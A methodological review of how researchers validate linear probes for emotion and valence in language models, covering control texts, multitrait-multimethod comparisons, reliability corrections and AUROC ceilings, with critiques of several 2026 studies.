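| Domain | Neutral partners in all six domains | – |
| People | Neutral partners with the same characters | – |
| Vividness | Vivid unemotional texts | – |
| Stakes | None | An engineer finishes a routine inspection of a sound dam above a town and goes to lunch |
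| Bad outcome | Partial: texts about pleasant emotions | A shop's freezer fails overnight, and the owner fills in the usual insurance form |
| Wrongdoing | Partial: texts about pleasant emotions | A ticket inspector records the fourth unpaid fare of her shift |
| Surprise | None | A clerk opens a box marked "envelopes", finds staples and changes the label |
| Sentence style | Partial: vivid texts, if they have the same short sentences | The father's fund has grown, but the text uses fragments and five-word sentences |

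The texts about pleasant emotions are evidence against two of the rival explanations, bad outcomes and wrongdoing. The AUROC of 1.000 covers every emotion, including ecstasy, so a feature that the ecstasy texts lack, such as a bad outcome, cannot explain the whole score. But a linear probe combines many clues, so it could use theft in one text and a sudden recovery in another. For a claim about rage alone, the pleasant texts do not help, and the rows for bad outcomes and wrongdoing are empty.

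Surprise is part of the construct for amazement, which is the intense form of surprise in Plutchik's scheme. For the other seven emotions, it is a confound. Texts in which an expected event causes the emotion would also help control for surprise, such as one about a widow grieving for a husband whose death she had expected for months.

Keeman says that his 24 earlier vivid texts match the emotional ones in sentence structure, but the only measure he reports is word count. Dokme and colleagues show how much a style control can change a conclusion. In 49 per cent of the errors that models made on emotional versions of maths problems, the model had softened or misread a constraint, and in 9 per cent it had stopped reasoning too early. Both types were about as common when the rewritten problem was neutral, so they came from rewriting in general. The only common type specific to emotional wording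 was distraction from the key numbers, which occurred in 30 per cent of the errors.

With 24 new texts per row, a perfect result would again be compatible with an error rate as high as 12 per cent. Lowering that upper limit to 5 per cent would take 59 texts without an error. Human readers would have to confirm that the texts are unemotional, since some readers may worry about the town below the dam.

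A probe that responded to one of these controls might still be useful. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) proposes nine checks for reading concepts from a model's neurons. Only two determine whether researchers may use the instrument at all, and the other seven limit what they may conclude from it. The rows of the table can work the same way. A probe that responded to the dam could still support the claim that a model distinguishes important events from routine ones, but not the claim that the model represents emotion.

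### Controls as fine as the claim

If a probe does not respond to the dam text, it has passed a control only if it was able to respond. A positive control with a large, obvious difference may not establish that ability. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), which studies emotion in audio, reports an analysis that found no effect even though its positive controls had passed. The researchers then calculated its statistical power and found that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a way to catch this problem before running a model. The researchers tested their statistics on simulated data, once with no effect and once with a planted effect of known size.

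In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (August 2026), Jisun applied a similar standard to the scoring of text. Jisun tried to make three models' replies more empathetic by changing the models' activations, and distinguished affective empathy (emotional warmth) from cognitive empathy (showing an understanding of what the other person is going through). Two language models and a trained classifier scored the replies. Jisun first checked whether each scorer could separate replies to emotional prompts from replies to neutral ones. The results are in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

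| Instrument | Affective, all three models | Cognitive, Llama-3.1-8B | Cognitive, Qwen2.5-7B | Cognitive, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.65 to 4.26 | 2.65 | 3.25 | 2.68 |
| Second language model | 2.98 to 3.26 | −0.06 | 0.36 | 1.53 |
| Classifier | 3.1 to 4.8 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

All three instruments passed this positive control for affective empathy. Because the classifier's input includes the prompt as well as the reply, it could have passed by detecting emotional prompts. Jisun therefore replaced every prompt with the same placeholder, and the affective separation hardly changed. For cognitive empathy, only GPT-4o separated the replies for all three models. The classifier could not distinguish Qwen's replies about someone's distress from its replies to factual questions, so a null result from the classifier would not have been evidence that the cognitive empathy of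 Qwen's replies was unchanged.

Passing with such different prompts did not guarantee that the classifier could detect the smaller changes being studied. Jisun therefore wrote 16 pairs of replies to emotional prompts. Both replies in a pair began and ended with the same warm sentences, but in the middle one described the person's specific experience and the other gave a generic acknowledgement. The cognitive score should differ between the two replies and the affective score should not, so each pair was a positive control for the cognitive score and a negative control for the affective score.

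The cognitive score did not reliably distinguish the more understanding reply in each pair from the less understanding one. On a scale from 0 to 2, it was on average 0.12 higher for the more understanding reply, and it was higher in 11 of 16 pairs (*p* = 0.16). The affective score, which should have stayed the same, fell by almost as much (0.09). The cognitive score had also not risen in the study's attempt to increase cognitive empathy, but because this control failed, Jisun calls that effect "unmeasurable" rather than absent.

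This is a sensible reading, but the control is itself underpowered. If the true difference were as large as the measured one, a test with 16 pairs would detect it only about 30 per cent of the time, and it would take nearly 60 pairs to detect it 80 per cent of the time. The failed control therefore leaves the classifier's sensitivity undemonstrated, but doesn't show that the classifier is insensitive. A separate test on 617 labelled replies is better evidence that the classifier is coarse, because it never chose the middle of its three levels of cognitive empathy.

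The classifier that Keeman ran on AIPsy-Affect succeeded on his keyword-rich texts, but this positive control used an easy contrast. It does not show that the classifier could identify an emotion from a situation alone.

Jisun also asked six volunteers to compare pairs of replies hand-written to differ in warmth or understanding. They chose the reply intended to be warmer in 23 of 42 judgements, and the one intended to show more understanding in 21 of 47, both close to chance. The volunteers may have been careless, or the pairs may not have differed as intended. The classifier was given a different set of 16 pairs, written by the same person. If readers cannot see the difference in those pairs either, the classifier's failure to separate them is weak evidence of a fault in the classifier.

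## Comparing emotions and methods: convergent and discriminant validity

A probe for rage could pass the controls for vividness, stakes and surprise and still respond just as strongly to terror, because those control texts contain no emotion. To claim that a model represents rage in particular, a researcher has to compare emotions with one another and measure each emotion in more than one way, since two measurements can agree only because they share a method.

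### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table for making both comparisons at once. They used it for traits of people, each measured by several methods, such as a questionnaire and ratings by friends. In emotion probing, the traits can be emotions and the methods can be kinds of text. The table below gives invented cosine similarities between vectors for anger and fear, with one vector per emotion computed from keyword-rich texts and another from keyword-free texts.

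| | Anger, keyword-rich | Fear, keyword-rich | Anger, keyword-free | Fear, keyword-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger, keyword-rich | (0.90) | | | |
| Fear, keyword-rich | 0.45 | (0.90) | | |
| Anger, keyword-free | 0.65 | 0.25 | (0.80) | |
| Fear, keyword-free | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | (0.80) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities. They show how closely a vector agrees with a second one computed from new texts of the same kind. Campbell and Fiske's conditions concern the two values for the same emotion in different kinds of text, 0.65 for anger and 0.60 for fear:

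1. They must be clearly above zero, which is the evidence for convergent validity.
2. They must exceed the values for different emotions in different kinds of text (0.25 and 0.20).
3. They must exceed the values for different emotions in the same kind of text (0.45 and 0.40).
4. With three or more emotions, the same emotions should resemble each other most, whichever texts the researcher uses.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose a researcher computes the vectors against neutral texts, and the vectors from keyword-rich texts mostly reflect the presence of emotion words. The anger and fear vectors from those texts might then have a similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.65 for the anger vectors from the two kinds of text. The vectors would fail the condition because two different emotions in one kind of text would be more similar than the same emotion in two kinds of text.

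Campbell and Fiske correlated scores across people. The closest equivalent here would be to train a probe for each of the four combinations, apply all four to the same new texts, and correlate their scores across those texts. Campbell and Fiske also wanted the methods to be as different as possible, but keyword-rich and keyword-free texts are not very different. The same model processes both, and the researcher usually takes the activation from the same token position and trains the same kind of probe. Agreement between these two methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between, for example, a probe trained on text about anger that the model processes and one trained on text about anger that it generates.

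In AIPsy-Affect, Keeman uses "discriminant validity" for the test with vivid unemotional texts. That test is narrower than Campbell and Fiske's conditions because it does not compare emotions with one another. AIPsy-Affect also contains only keyword-free texts, so filling in the matrix would require adding a second kind of text.

### The same emotion in two kinds of text

The older study, *Whether, Not Which*, includes 80 keyword-rich and 96 keyword-free emotional texts. Keeman compared the activations for the two sets at the layer where his probes worked best.

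| Model | Similarity, same emotion | Similarity, different emotions | Cohen's *d* | Clustering by emotion | Clustering by text type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B instruct | 0.940 | 0.938 | −0.06 | 0.040 | 0.129 |
| Llama-1B base | – | – | – | 0.042 | 0.108 |
| Llama-8B instruct | 0.887 | 0.780 | 2.31 | 0.091 | 0.066 |
| Llama-8B base | 0.956 | 0.945 | 1.21 | 0.044 | 0.117 |
| Gemma-9B instruct | 0.956 | 0.958 | 1.05 | 0.038 | 0.133 |
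| Gemma-9B base | 0.977 | 0.962 | 2.02 | 0.089 | 0.072 |

The two similarity columns compare keyword-rich with keyword-free texts, so they are relevant to the second condition. Llama-8B instruct clearly meets it. On average, an emotion such as grief in one kind of text is more similar to the same emotion in the other kind than to a different emotion such as rage. In Gemma-9B instruct, different emotions are very slightly more similar than the same emotion.

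Some of the effect sizes cannot be right, because Cohen's *d* must have the same sign as the difference between the averages. For Gemma-9B instruct, the difference is −0.002 but *d* is 1.05, a large effect in the opposite direction. For Llama-1B instruct, the difference is +0.002 but *d* is −0.06. The paper also reports inconsistent values for the differences. For Llama-8B base, the difference is 0.011 in one table and 0.001 in two others, and for Gemma-9B base it is 0.015 in one and 0.024 in another. The result for Llama-8B instruct is far too large for such discrepancies to matter, but differences of around 0.01 can't support a conclusion either way.

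A similarity of 0.956 is not strong evidence of convergence by itself, because the activations for unrelated texts can also be very similar. In many models, activations share a large component that doesn't depend on what a particular text says. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) reports that 20 unrelated neutral sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday", had an average similarity of 0.49 in one model and 0.997 in another.

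The shared component also makes real differences look small. In Llama-8B base, different emotions already have a similarity of 0.945, so matching the emotion can raise it by at most 0.055. The observed increase is 0.011, a fifth of that. In Llama-8B instruct, the observed increase is 0.107 out of a possible 0.220, or about half. Subtracting the average activation before comparing the texts would remove most of the problem.

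Keeman's clustering scores come closer to testing the third condition. He used the silhouette score. For each text, *a* is the average distance to the other texts in its group and *b* is the average distance to the texts in the nearest other group. The score is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

The clustering score approaches 1 for tight, well-separated groups and is near 0 for overlapping groups. In four of the six models, the activations cluster more by text type than by emotion, which suggests that the method has a larger effect than the emotion. Keeman concludes that the presence of keywords dominates the geometry in these models.

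That conclusion has two problems. The clusters could come from the other differences between the two sets, such as author and narrator. The comparison also favours text type, because *b* refers to the nearest other group. With eight emotions, the nearest of the seven other groups is likely to be fairly close, whereas with two text types there is only one other group. Comparing two emotions at a time would be fairer. Even the largest score, 0.133, indicates groups that overlap heavily.

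### Probes that transfer

Keeman also trained probes to tell the eight emotions apart in one kind of text and tested them on the other. Every probe did better when trained on the keyword-free texts and tested on the keyword-rich ones than the reverse. He takes this to mean that keyword-free texts yield a purer emotion signal, while probes trained on keyword-rich texts rely on words that the keyword-free texts lack.

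A simpler explanation is that keyword-rich texts are easier to classify. Probes trained and tested on them score between 0.999 and 1.000, while probes trained and tested on keyword-free texts score between 0.93 and 0.99. To allow for this, the last two columns of the table show the transferred probe's score minus chance (0.5), divided by the same difference for a probe trained on the target texts.

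| Model | AUROC, rich to free | AUROC, free to rich | Share kept, rich to free | Share kept, free to rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B instruct | 0.809 | 0.924 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Llama-1B base | 0.852 | 0.961 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Llama-8B instruct | 0.925 | 0.950 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Llama-8B base | 0.927 | 0.947 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-9B instruct | 0.921 | 0.956 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-9B base | 0.943 | 0.958 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

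The asymmetry remains in the two smallest models, where Keeman's interpretation may be correct. It almost disappears in both Llama-8B models and Gemma-9B base. Another table in the paper gives the rich-to-free scores for Llama-8B as 0.904 and 0.917 instead of 0.925 and 0.927, a discrepancy about as large as the asymmetry.

Successful transfer is good evidence for the second condition, because a grief probe scores high on the other set only if it ranks the grief texts there above those for other emotions. In Gemma-9B instruct, cosine similarity showed no difference between same-emotion and different-emotion pairs, yet the probes transfer at 0.921 and 0.956. A probe can pick out the few directions that carry the emotion, while cosine similarity depends on the whole activation. The two kinds of text therefore seem to share some information about emotion in this model, but it makes up a small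 part of the activations.

The shared information might still be about topics, such as deaths in the grief texts of both sets. The averages also don't show which emotions the probes confuse. A full matrix for eight emotions and two kinds of text would have 120 entries, not counting the reliabilities. Eight would compare an emotion with itself across the two kinds of text, and the other 112 would compare different emotions, showing whether loathing, for example, is distinct from rage.

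### Reading about an emotion and writing about it

Keeman varied the texts and kept the rest of the method fixed. Jeong compared models given the same texts, and also compared two ways of obtaining vectors from one model.

The study covers 12 models with one to eight billion parameters. Jeong gave each model short third-person passages about 20 emotions and a neutral category. He averaged the activations at the last token for each category and subtracted the average over all 21. Vectors from different models have different lengths and can't be compared directly, so he computed the cosine distance between every two categories within a model, which gives 210 distances. He then correlated the rankings of these distances between models. The correlation is high if, for example, "nervous" is close to "anxious" and far from "blissful" in both models.

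Among the instruction-tuned models of five families, the correlations ranged from 0.742 (Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1) to 0.919 (Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.1) and averaged 0.834. Jeong excluded a sixth family, Gemma-3 1B, because its base model's activations are so alike that the distances are unreliable.

Jeong concludes that the geometry of emotion is much the same across architectures. The models agree, but they were all given the same passages. If the passages about anger and hostility use similar words, every competent model will place the two emotions close together. Agreement between models shows that they respond similarly to the passages, which may differ in more than emotion. To find out how much the wording contributes, one could compute the same 210 distances from word counts and correlate them with the models' distances.

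The second comparison was between reading and writing. Jeong had two models write stories about each emotion and took the activation from the middle of each story. The distances from reading and from writing correlated at only 0.091 within Mistral 7B and 0.355 within Llama 3.1 8B, so the method mattered far more than the model. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this looks like a failure of convergent validity.

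But the two methods differed in more than whether the model was reading or writing. The reading vectors came from the last token, at the layer that best separated the categories. The writing vectors came from a different token at the middle layer, and Jeong subtracted the activations for neutral stories instead of the overall average. Any of these choices could lower the correlation. A fairer test would have a model write the stories and then read them back, using the same layer, tokens and baseline for both.

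Jeong's results suggest that such choices matter. Two versions of the writing method, with different prompts, numbers of stories and layers, correlated at only 0.019 in Mistral and 0.033 in Llama. These figures need caution because, in one version, the model ran at lower numerical precision according to the text but not according to a figure caption. When Jeong changed only the precision, the correlations were 0.215 and 0.527.

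### How unreliable vectors limit agreement

An emotion vector computed from a few texts is noisy, and researchers should not expect two noisy measurements to agree closely even when they measure the same thing. Before treating low agreement as a failure of validity, they should check how closely each vector matches one computed for the same emotion, by the same method, from different texts.

Researchers usually run a split-half test, in which they divide the texts into two groups at random, compute a vector from each, and compare the vectors. *From Stories to Features* reports such a test on an unusually large scale. Language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of 1,036 contrasts, such as honesty and deception, and the researchers computed a vector for each contrast.

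| Stories per side | AUROC on new stories | Cosine similarity of two independent vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 500 (halves of the full set) | – | 0.994–0.995 |

With eight stories per side, the vectors already separated new stories well, although two vectors for the same contrast pointed in quite different directions. A vector only has to point roughly the right way to rank most stories correctly, so a good AUROC does not show that the researcher has found a stable direction.

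A simple model explains most of the pattern. Suppose each vector is the sum of a true direction and random noise whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of stories, *n*. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the noise in one vector is almost perpendicular to the noise in the other, and the expected similarity is

*r* = *n* / (*n* + *k*)

where *k* is the variance of the noise from a single story relative to the squared length of the true vector. A similarity of 0.43 at eight stories gives a *k* of about 10.6. The formula then predicts 0.92 at 128 stories, which matches the test, and 0.98 at 500, slightly below the reported value.

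If Keeman's older texts were as noisy as these stories, a vector from his 12 keyword-free texts for one emotion would have a reliability of 0.53, and one from his 10 keyword-rich texts would have a reliability of 0.49. The highest agreement we could expect between two different measurements is the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

√(0.53 × 0.49) ≈ 0.51

Even if the model represented grief identically in both kinds of text, the two grief vectors would have a similarity of about 0.51. Someone who expected 0.9 would wrongly conclude that the methods disagreed. His texts may be less noisy than the stories, which cover five languages and ten genres, but checking this would require a split-half test.

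AIPsy-Affect has 24 texts for each emotion, which is enough for a rough test. A researcher could split them into two groups of 12, keeping each neutral partner with its text, and average the similarity between the two groups' vectors over many random splits. Since each vector uses only half the texts, this similarity, *r*, understates the reliability of the full vector, which is 2*r* / (1 + *r*). If *r* were 0.53, the full vector's reliability would be 0.69. A split by domain, with three of the six domains in each half, would also be useful. If random halves agreed much better than halves with different domains, part of their agreement would come from sharing the same kinds of situation.

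Noise may account for some of the disagreement in Jeong's study as well. For the writing vectors, he generated ten stories from each of five prompts, but had the model always choose the most probable next token. This produces the same story each time a prompt is repeated, so the 50 stories for an emotion were probably only five different ones. One of the two versions that hardly correlated seems to have used a single story per emotion. Without reliabilities for these vectors, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the methods.

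Researchers can correct for noise by dividing the observed agreement by its expected maximum. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) used a similar correction in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*. They gave language models a student's answers to one psychological questionnaire and asked them to predict the student's answers to others. The larger models exaggerated the correlations found among 272 students. Models with at least seven billion parameters still exaggerated them by 19 to 39 per cent after the researchers corrected for noise in the students' answers, which lowers the human correlations.

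The correction accounts only for random noise. If all the rage texts have short sentences, both halves of the set will too, and this flaw will make the vector look more reliable.

### A valence direction with four kinds of evidence

Few studies test a direction against several kinds of validity evidence at once. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does so for valence, using a game instead of stories. A model makes 15 moves in an 11-by-11-tile maze described only in text. At some point, an unavoidable wind carries it to a tile that either adds 15 points to its score or subtracts 15. In half the games, a message announces which tile it will be three moves in advance.

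Li and colleagues computed a direction by subtracting the average activation after bad outcomes from the average after good ones. They asked whether this direction measured valence, meaning how good or bad an outcome was. If it did, the same outcome should give the same reading however the model learns about it. They used four models, plus a copy of one of them, Qwen3-4B, that they trained by reinforcement learning to do well in mazes.

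| Validity | Prediction | Qwen3-4B | After maze training | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent | A direction fitted to scores written as numbers also works on sentences | Keeps 87% of its excess AUROC | 97% | Supported |
| Discriminant | An earlier announcement makes no difference | Keeps 24% | 40% | Not supported |
| Nomological | The direction helps predict the score still to come | Adds 4% of the explained variance | 30% | Supported only after training |
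| Causal | Removing the direction weakens the announcement's effect on moves | Weakens it by 2% | 19% | Partly supported after training |

#### Convergent validity

After the wind, the game reported the change in score as a number, such as +15, or in a sentence. The researchers fitted the direction on 100 maze layouts and tested it on 200 others. In Qwen3-4B, a direction fitted to numbers had an AUROC of 0.670 on numbers and 0.648 on sentences. Its excess over chance fell from 0.170 to 0.148, so it kept the 87 per cent shown in the table. Every other model kept at least as much when the direction was fitted to numbers and tested on sentences, but models kept only between 37 and 88 per cent when it was fitted to sentences and tested on numbers.

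This supports convergent validity, but in most of the models there was little signal to transfer. When Li and colleagues asked directly whether the score had gone up or down, every model always answered correctly. But the direction separated good from bad outcomes at 0.58 to 0.69 in all the models except GPT-oss-20B, where it reached 0.94. The models evidently had information about the outcome that the direction mostly did not capture. Presenting the outcome as a number and presenting it in a sentence are also quite similar methods, since both state it explicitly.

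#### Discriminant validity

In Qwen3-4B, a direction fitted to announced outcomes reached an AUROC of 0.830 on other announced outcomes but only 0.580 on unannounced ones. The game had reported the score in both cases, and the announcement should not matter once the model has seen the result. Across the models, the direction kept between 24 and 55 per cent of its excess over chance when tested on unannounced outcomes.

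Some of this loss arises because unannounced outcomes are harder to read with any direction, which also explains the asymmetry in Keeman's transfer results. Even a direction fitted to unannounced outcomes reached only 0.670 in Qwen3-4B. Measured against that score, the transferred direction keeps 47 per cent of the excess, not 24. By the same calculation, it keeps about half in Qwen3-8B and GPT-oss-20B and loses nothing in Gemma-3-4B. The announcement therefore matters in three of the four original models, but the published ratios overstate how much.

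Li and colleagues also edited the record of finished games. Replacing the announcement with its opposite eliminated the difference in the reading between good and bad outcomes one move after the wind, while replacing the sentence about where the wind had carried the model reduced it by only 18 per cent. They take this as evidence that the remembered announcement dominates the reading. However, because these games did not report the score and the sentence about the landing place gave only coordinates, only the announcement indicated whether the wind would lead to a good or a bad tile. Changing it therefore also changed the model's evidence about the outcome, which a measure of valence should reflect. Repeating the edit in games that do report the score would be a better test.

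A dependence on history counts against the valence interpretation only under some definitions of valence. Someone who has expected a loss for days may feel differently from someone surprised by it, as appraisal theories would predict. Li and colleagues accept that their results are compatible with a construct that includes expectation. They reject only the claim that the direction measures how good the outcome is regardless of how the model learned of it. The same question of definition arises with AIPsy-Affect. A father who has suspected his brother for months may or may not count as equally enraged as one who suspected nothing, and researchers should decide which before testing a rage vector on his story.

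#### Nomological validity

On Cronbach and Meehl's account, a direction that measures value should behave as a theory of value predicts, so the gap between good and bad readings should grow as an announced event approaches. The gap grew in Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-oss-20B but shrank in Gemma-3-4B.

The direction should also help predict how many points the model will collect in the rest of the game. Li and colleagues predicted this from the model's position, the number of moves and similar facts, then measured how much the direction added. They had decided in advance that it should contribute at least 10 per cent of the explained variance. In the four original models it contributed less than 4 per cent, so the direction fails this test, and the evidence from timing is mixed. After maze training, its contribution in Qwen3-4B rose to 30 per cent.

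#### Causal validity

Steering gave a more favourable result than removal. Li and colleagues shifted Qwen3-4B's activations along the direction by as much as a bad announcement does, and this changed 3.8 per cent of the model's moves. Shifts of the same size in random directions changed at most 1 per cent. The direction can therefore influence behaviour, but steering along it had a much smaller effect than a real bad announcement, which changed about 41 per cent of moves.

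To test whether the announcement affects the model's moves through this direction, the researchers removed the direction from the activations. The moves after good and bad announcements differed 31.3 per cent of the time before the removal and 30.3 per cent after it. Removing similar directions at three layers also had little effect before maze training, but after training it reduced the difference by about a fifth. The model may carry the information along other directions, or recover it from earlier tokens whose activations the researchers didn't change.

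The improvements after maze training come from a single training run. In a second run with smaller batches and a different learning schedule, the direction contributed 8.8 per cent to predicting the remaining score, close to the 10 per cent threshold.

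## What a probe's score on these texts means

Most directions in the maze study separated good outcomes from bad ones only modestly. Keeman's emotion probes, by contrast, score so close to perfect that it is hard to tell what their scores depend on.

Keeman trained linear probes at every layer of six models on his older texts and scored them by five-fold cross-validation. He split the texts into five groups with the same mix of labels, trained a probe on four groups and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this so that each group was the test group once. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer and the layer by which affect detection reached its ceiling.

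| Model | Affect detection | Ceiling reached by layer | Categorisation, keyword-rich | Categorisation, keyword-free | 95% interval, keyword-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B instruct | 1.000 | 4 of 16 (25%) | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.904–0.963 |
| Llama-1B base | 1.000 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.941–0.967 |
| Llama-8B instruct | 1.000 | 3 of 32 (9%) | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.970–0.993 |
| Llama-8B base | 1.000 | 4 of 32 (13%) | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.972–1.003 |
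| Gemma-9B instruct | 0.999 | 4 of 42 (10%) | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.975–0.998 |
| Gemma-9B base | 1.000 | 5 of 42 (12%) | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.981–0.997 |

Keeman infers from these scores that the models have two separable mechanisms. "Affect reception" detects that a text is emotionally significant, works in the early layers and does not need emotion words. "Emotion categorisation" identifies the emotion, relies partly on emotion words and improves with model size. He also cites patching and knockout experiments, but his claim starts from the gap between the two kinds of probe score.

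### How good a score of 0.933 is

The chance level for categorisation is an AUROC of 0.5, not the 12.5 per cent that Keeman gives. His figure is the accuracy expected from guessing among eight equally common emotions. An AUROC for eight classes is an average over two-way comparisons, usually either each emotion against the other seven or each of the 28 pairs of emotions. Keeman doesn't say which he used, but guessing gives 0.5 in both. The fall from 0.999 to 0.933 in Llama-1B instruct is therefore 13 per cent of the distance from a perfect score to chance, about twice his figure of 6.6 per cent. In Gemma-9B base, the fall is about 2 per cent of that distance.

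A probe with an AUROC of 0.933 can also choose the wrong emotion for many texts. Suppose it gives each text eight scores, one per emotion, and the scores are independent and normally distributed, with a higher mean for the right emotion. If the AUROC for each emotion is 0.933, the right emotion gets the highest score only about 74 per cent of the time.

The average could hide a complete failure on one emotion. Seven emotions at 1.000 and an eighth at 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, would also average 0.933. Models' own answers can be much better for some emotions than for others. *From Syntax to Emotion* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) reports that when Gemma-2-9B was asked which of six emotions a text implied, its F1 was 0.84 for joy and 0.24 for surprise. Keeman's probes may not be this uneven, but he would need to report a score for each emotion to show that.

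One interval in the table has an upper end of 1.003, but an AUROC cannot exceed 1. Keeman probably averaged the five test scores and added and subtracted the same margin. Such intervals tend to be too narrow, because any two of the five training sets share three-quarters of their texts. The improvement with model size is still credible, since the 1B models score well below the rest. He also says the base models do better than their instruction-tuned versions, but the intervals overlap in all three pairs.

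### One mechanism could produce both scores

Keeman argues that detecting emotional significance is a simpler computation than identifying the emotion, so it should appear earlier and more reliably. But a simpler task will usually get a higher score whether or not it has its own mechanism. Someone who can always tell birds from fish but sometimes confuses a sparrow with a finch does not need a separate mechanism for each task.

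The ceiling on AUROC makes the gap even harder to interpret. If two groups of scores are normally distributed and their averages are *d* standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(*d* / √2)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. Suppose that with emotion words in the texts, *d* is 8 for detection and 5 for categorisation. Both AUROCs round to 1.000. Now suppose that removing the words reduces both separations by 40 per cent, to 4.8 and 3. The AUROC for detection still rounds to 1.000, but the AUROC for categorisation falls to 0.983, close to the 0.981 that Keeman found in Llama-8B instruct. Both tasks have lost the same share of their signal, and only one score shows it.

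The study also has no detection score for keyword-rich texts, because the keyword-rich set contained 80 emotional texts and no neutral ones. Keeman nevertheless concludes that removing the keywords doesn't affect detection. The score can't have fallen, since it is at the maximum, but emotional and neutral texts may be less widely separated without the keywords.

The detection probes also trained on more texts, about 77 emotional and 77 neutral in each round of cross-validation. The categorisation probes had fewer than ten texts per emotion, which makes for noisier directions.

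A linear probe can detect affect even in a model that has no general representation of it. If each emotion moved the activations along its own direction, a probe could add up the eight directions. Detection should then be the harder task, because the sum would include the noise from all eight. But detection was easier in all six models, which suggests that Keeman's emotional texts share something beyond their particular emotions. This is a point in his favour, although they could share stakes or trouble instead of affect.

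A fairer comparison would give both tasks two classes of equal size. One probe would separate the 12 rage texts from their 12 neutral partners, and another would separate the 12 rage texts from the 12 grief texts. The researcher would report the separation *d* as well as the AUROC, and repeat the procedure for every emotion.

Even then, a larger separation for detection would not show that detection has its own mechanism. Neuropsychologists have the same problem with brain injuries. A patient who notices that people are upset but cannot tell anger from grief may have lost one of two abilities, or may just find the second task harder. The case for two abilities is much stronger if another patient shows the reverse pattern. A linear probe could show the reverse pattern if joyful texts lay on one side of the neutral texts and sad ones on the other. It could then tell joy from sadness but could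 not separate both from neutral. Keeman's scores include no case in which categorisation succeeds and detection fails.

Keido Labs also lists an ongoing study, "Orthogonal Subspaces", which reports that detection and categorisation occupy perpendicular directions in the residual stream. Even if this is right, it would be weak evidence for two mechanisms, because two random directions in a 2,048-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about ±0.02. The detection direction is also usually computed as *μ* − *μ*₀ and the direction for each emotion as *μ*ₖ − *μ*, where *μ*ₖ is the average activation for emotion *k*, *μ* is the average over all eight emotions and *μ*₀ is the average for neutral texts. The eight emotion directions then add up to zero, so their dot products with the detection direction also add up to zero, whatever the model does. An average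 near zero would therefore be no evidence of two mechanisms, and the lab would have to show that each emotion's direction is closer to perpendicular to the detection direction than chance would make it.

### What an early ceiling suggests

Keeman describes the perfect detection scores as consistent with early saturation rather than overfitting. But a probe has as many weights at layer 4 as at layer 12, so it can overfit just as easily at either. The early ceiling is better evidence of what kind of cue the probe uses. Near the input, activations still depend heavily on individual words and their neighbours, so a cue available by layer 3 of 32 may be fairly simple, such as words for loss and damage or a run of short sentences. This is not certain, because three layers of attention can already combine information from different parts of a text.

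The test with vivid unemotional texts gives a reason to distrust the earliest perfect scores. In Llama-1B instruct, detection first reached an AUROC of 1.000 at layer 4. Keeman reports that the vivid texts had an average probability of being emotional of 0.32 at layer 0, below 0.17 by layer 7 and 0.04 at layer 10. If the fall was steady, the probe at layer 4 separated emotional from neutral texts perfectly while still giving vivid texts at least four times the probability they received at layer 10. The AUROC stayed at 1.000, so it could not reflect this improvement. Keeman sees the fall as evidence that the model works out emotional meaning between the early and middle layers. That is plausible, but then he should date affect detection to layer 10, where he has evidence that vividness doesn't explain the probe's score, rather than to layer 4.

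Shu and colleagues used a different method and found emotion in late layers. They gave Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B 9,870 texts from four corpora, including crowd-enVENT and EXPRESS, and recorded the activations at the end of a prompt asking for the implied emotion. They used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features, each with a short description of the texts that activate it. They kept the 5 per cent of features most active for each emotion and grouped their descriptions into 82 topics. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the topics into syntax, concepts and emotion.

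In all three models, syntax features appeared first, then concept features, then emotion features. A category counted as appearing once its activation exceeded 5 per cent of its maximum for at least five layers in a row. Shu and colleagues suggest that probes that succeed in the middle layers probably rely on concepts that go along with emotions. Keeman also studied one of their models, Gemma-2-9B. Its emotion features are mostly in the later layers, but Keeman's detection probes had reached their ceiling by layer 5 of 42.

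The two results conflict less than they seem to. When GPT-4o-mini sorted the topics, the emotion category covered expressions of emotion and explicitly emotional language, while events and situations belonged under concepts. A feature that responded to a betrayal would therefore count as a concept, even if it was what Keeman means by affect reception. Shu and colleagues also kept only the most active features, whereas a probe can combine hundreds of weak ones. Their study doesn't rule out early affect detection, but it does show that a probe could succeed in early layers without using any feature that would be described as emotion.

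Researchers could test this with the public autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B by running Keeman's matched pairs through the model and listing the layer 5 features that differ most within each pair. If these were mostly features for punctuation, money and medical terms, the detection score at that layer would be poor evidence of affect. Features for harm or broken promises would better support Keeman's account.

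### Why only held-out scores count

A text's activation vector in Llama-1B has 2,048 entries. To give text *i* a chosen score *y*ᵢ, a probe needs weights *w* such that

*w* · *h*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ

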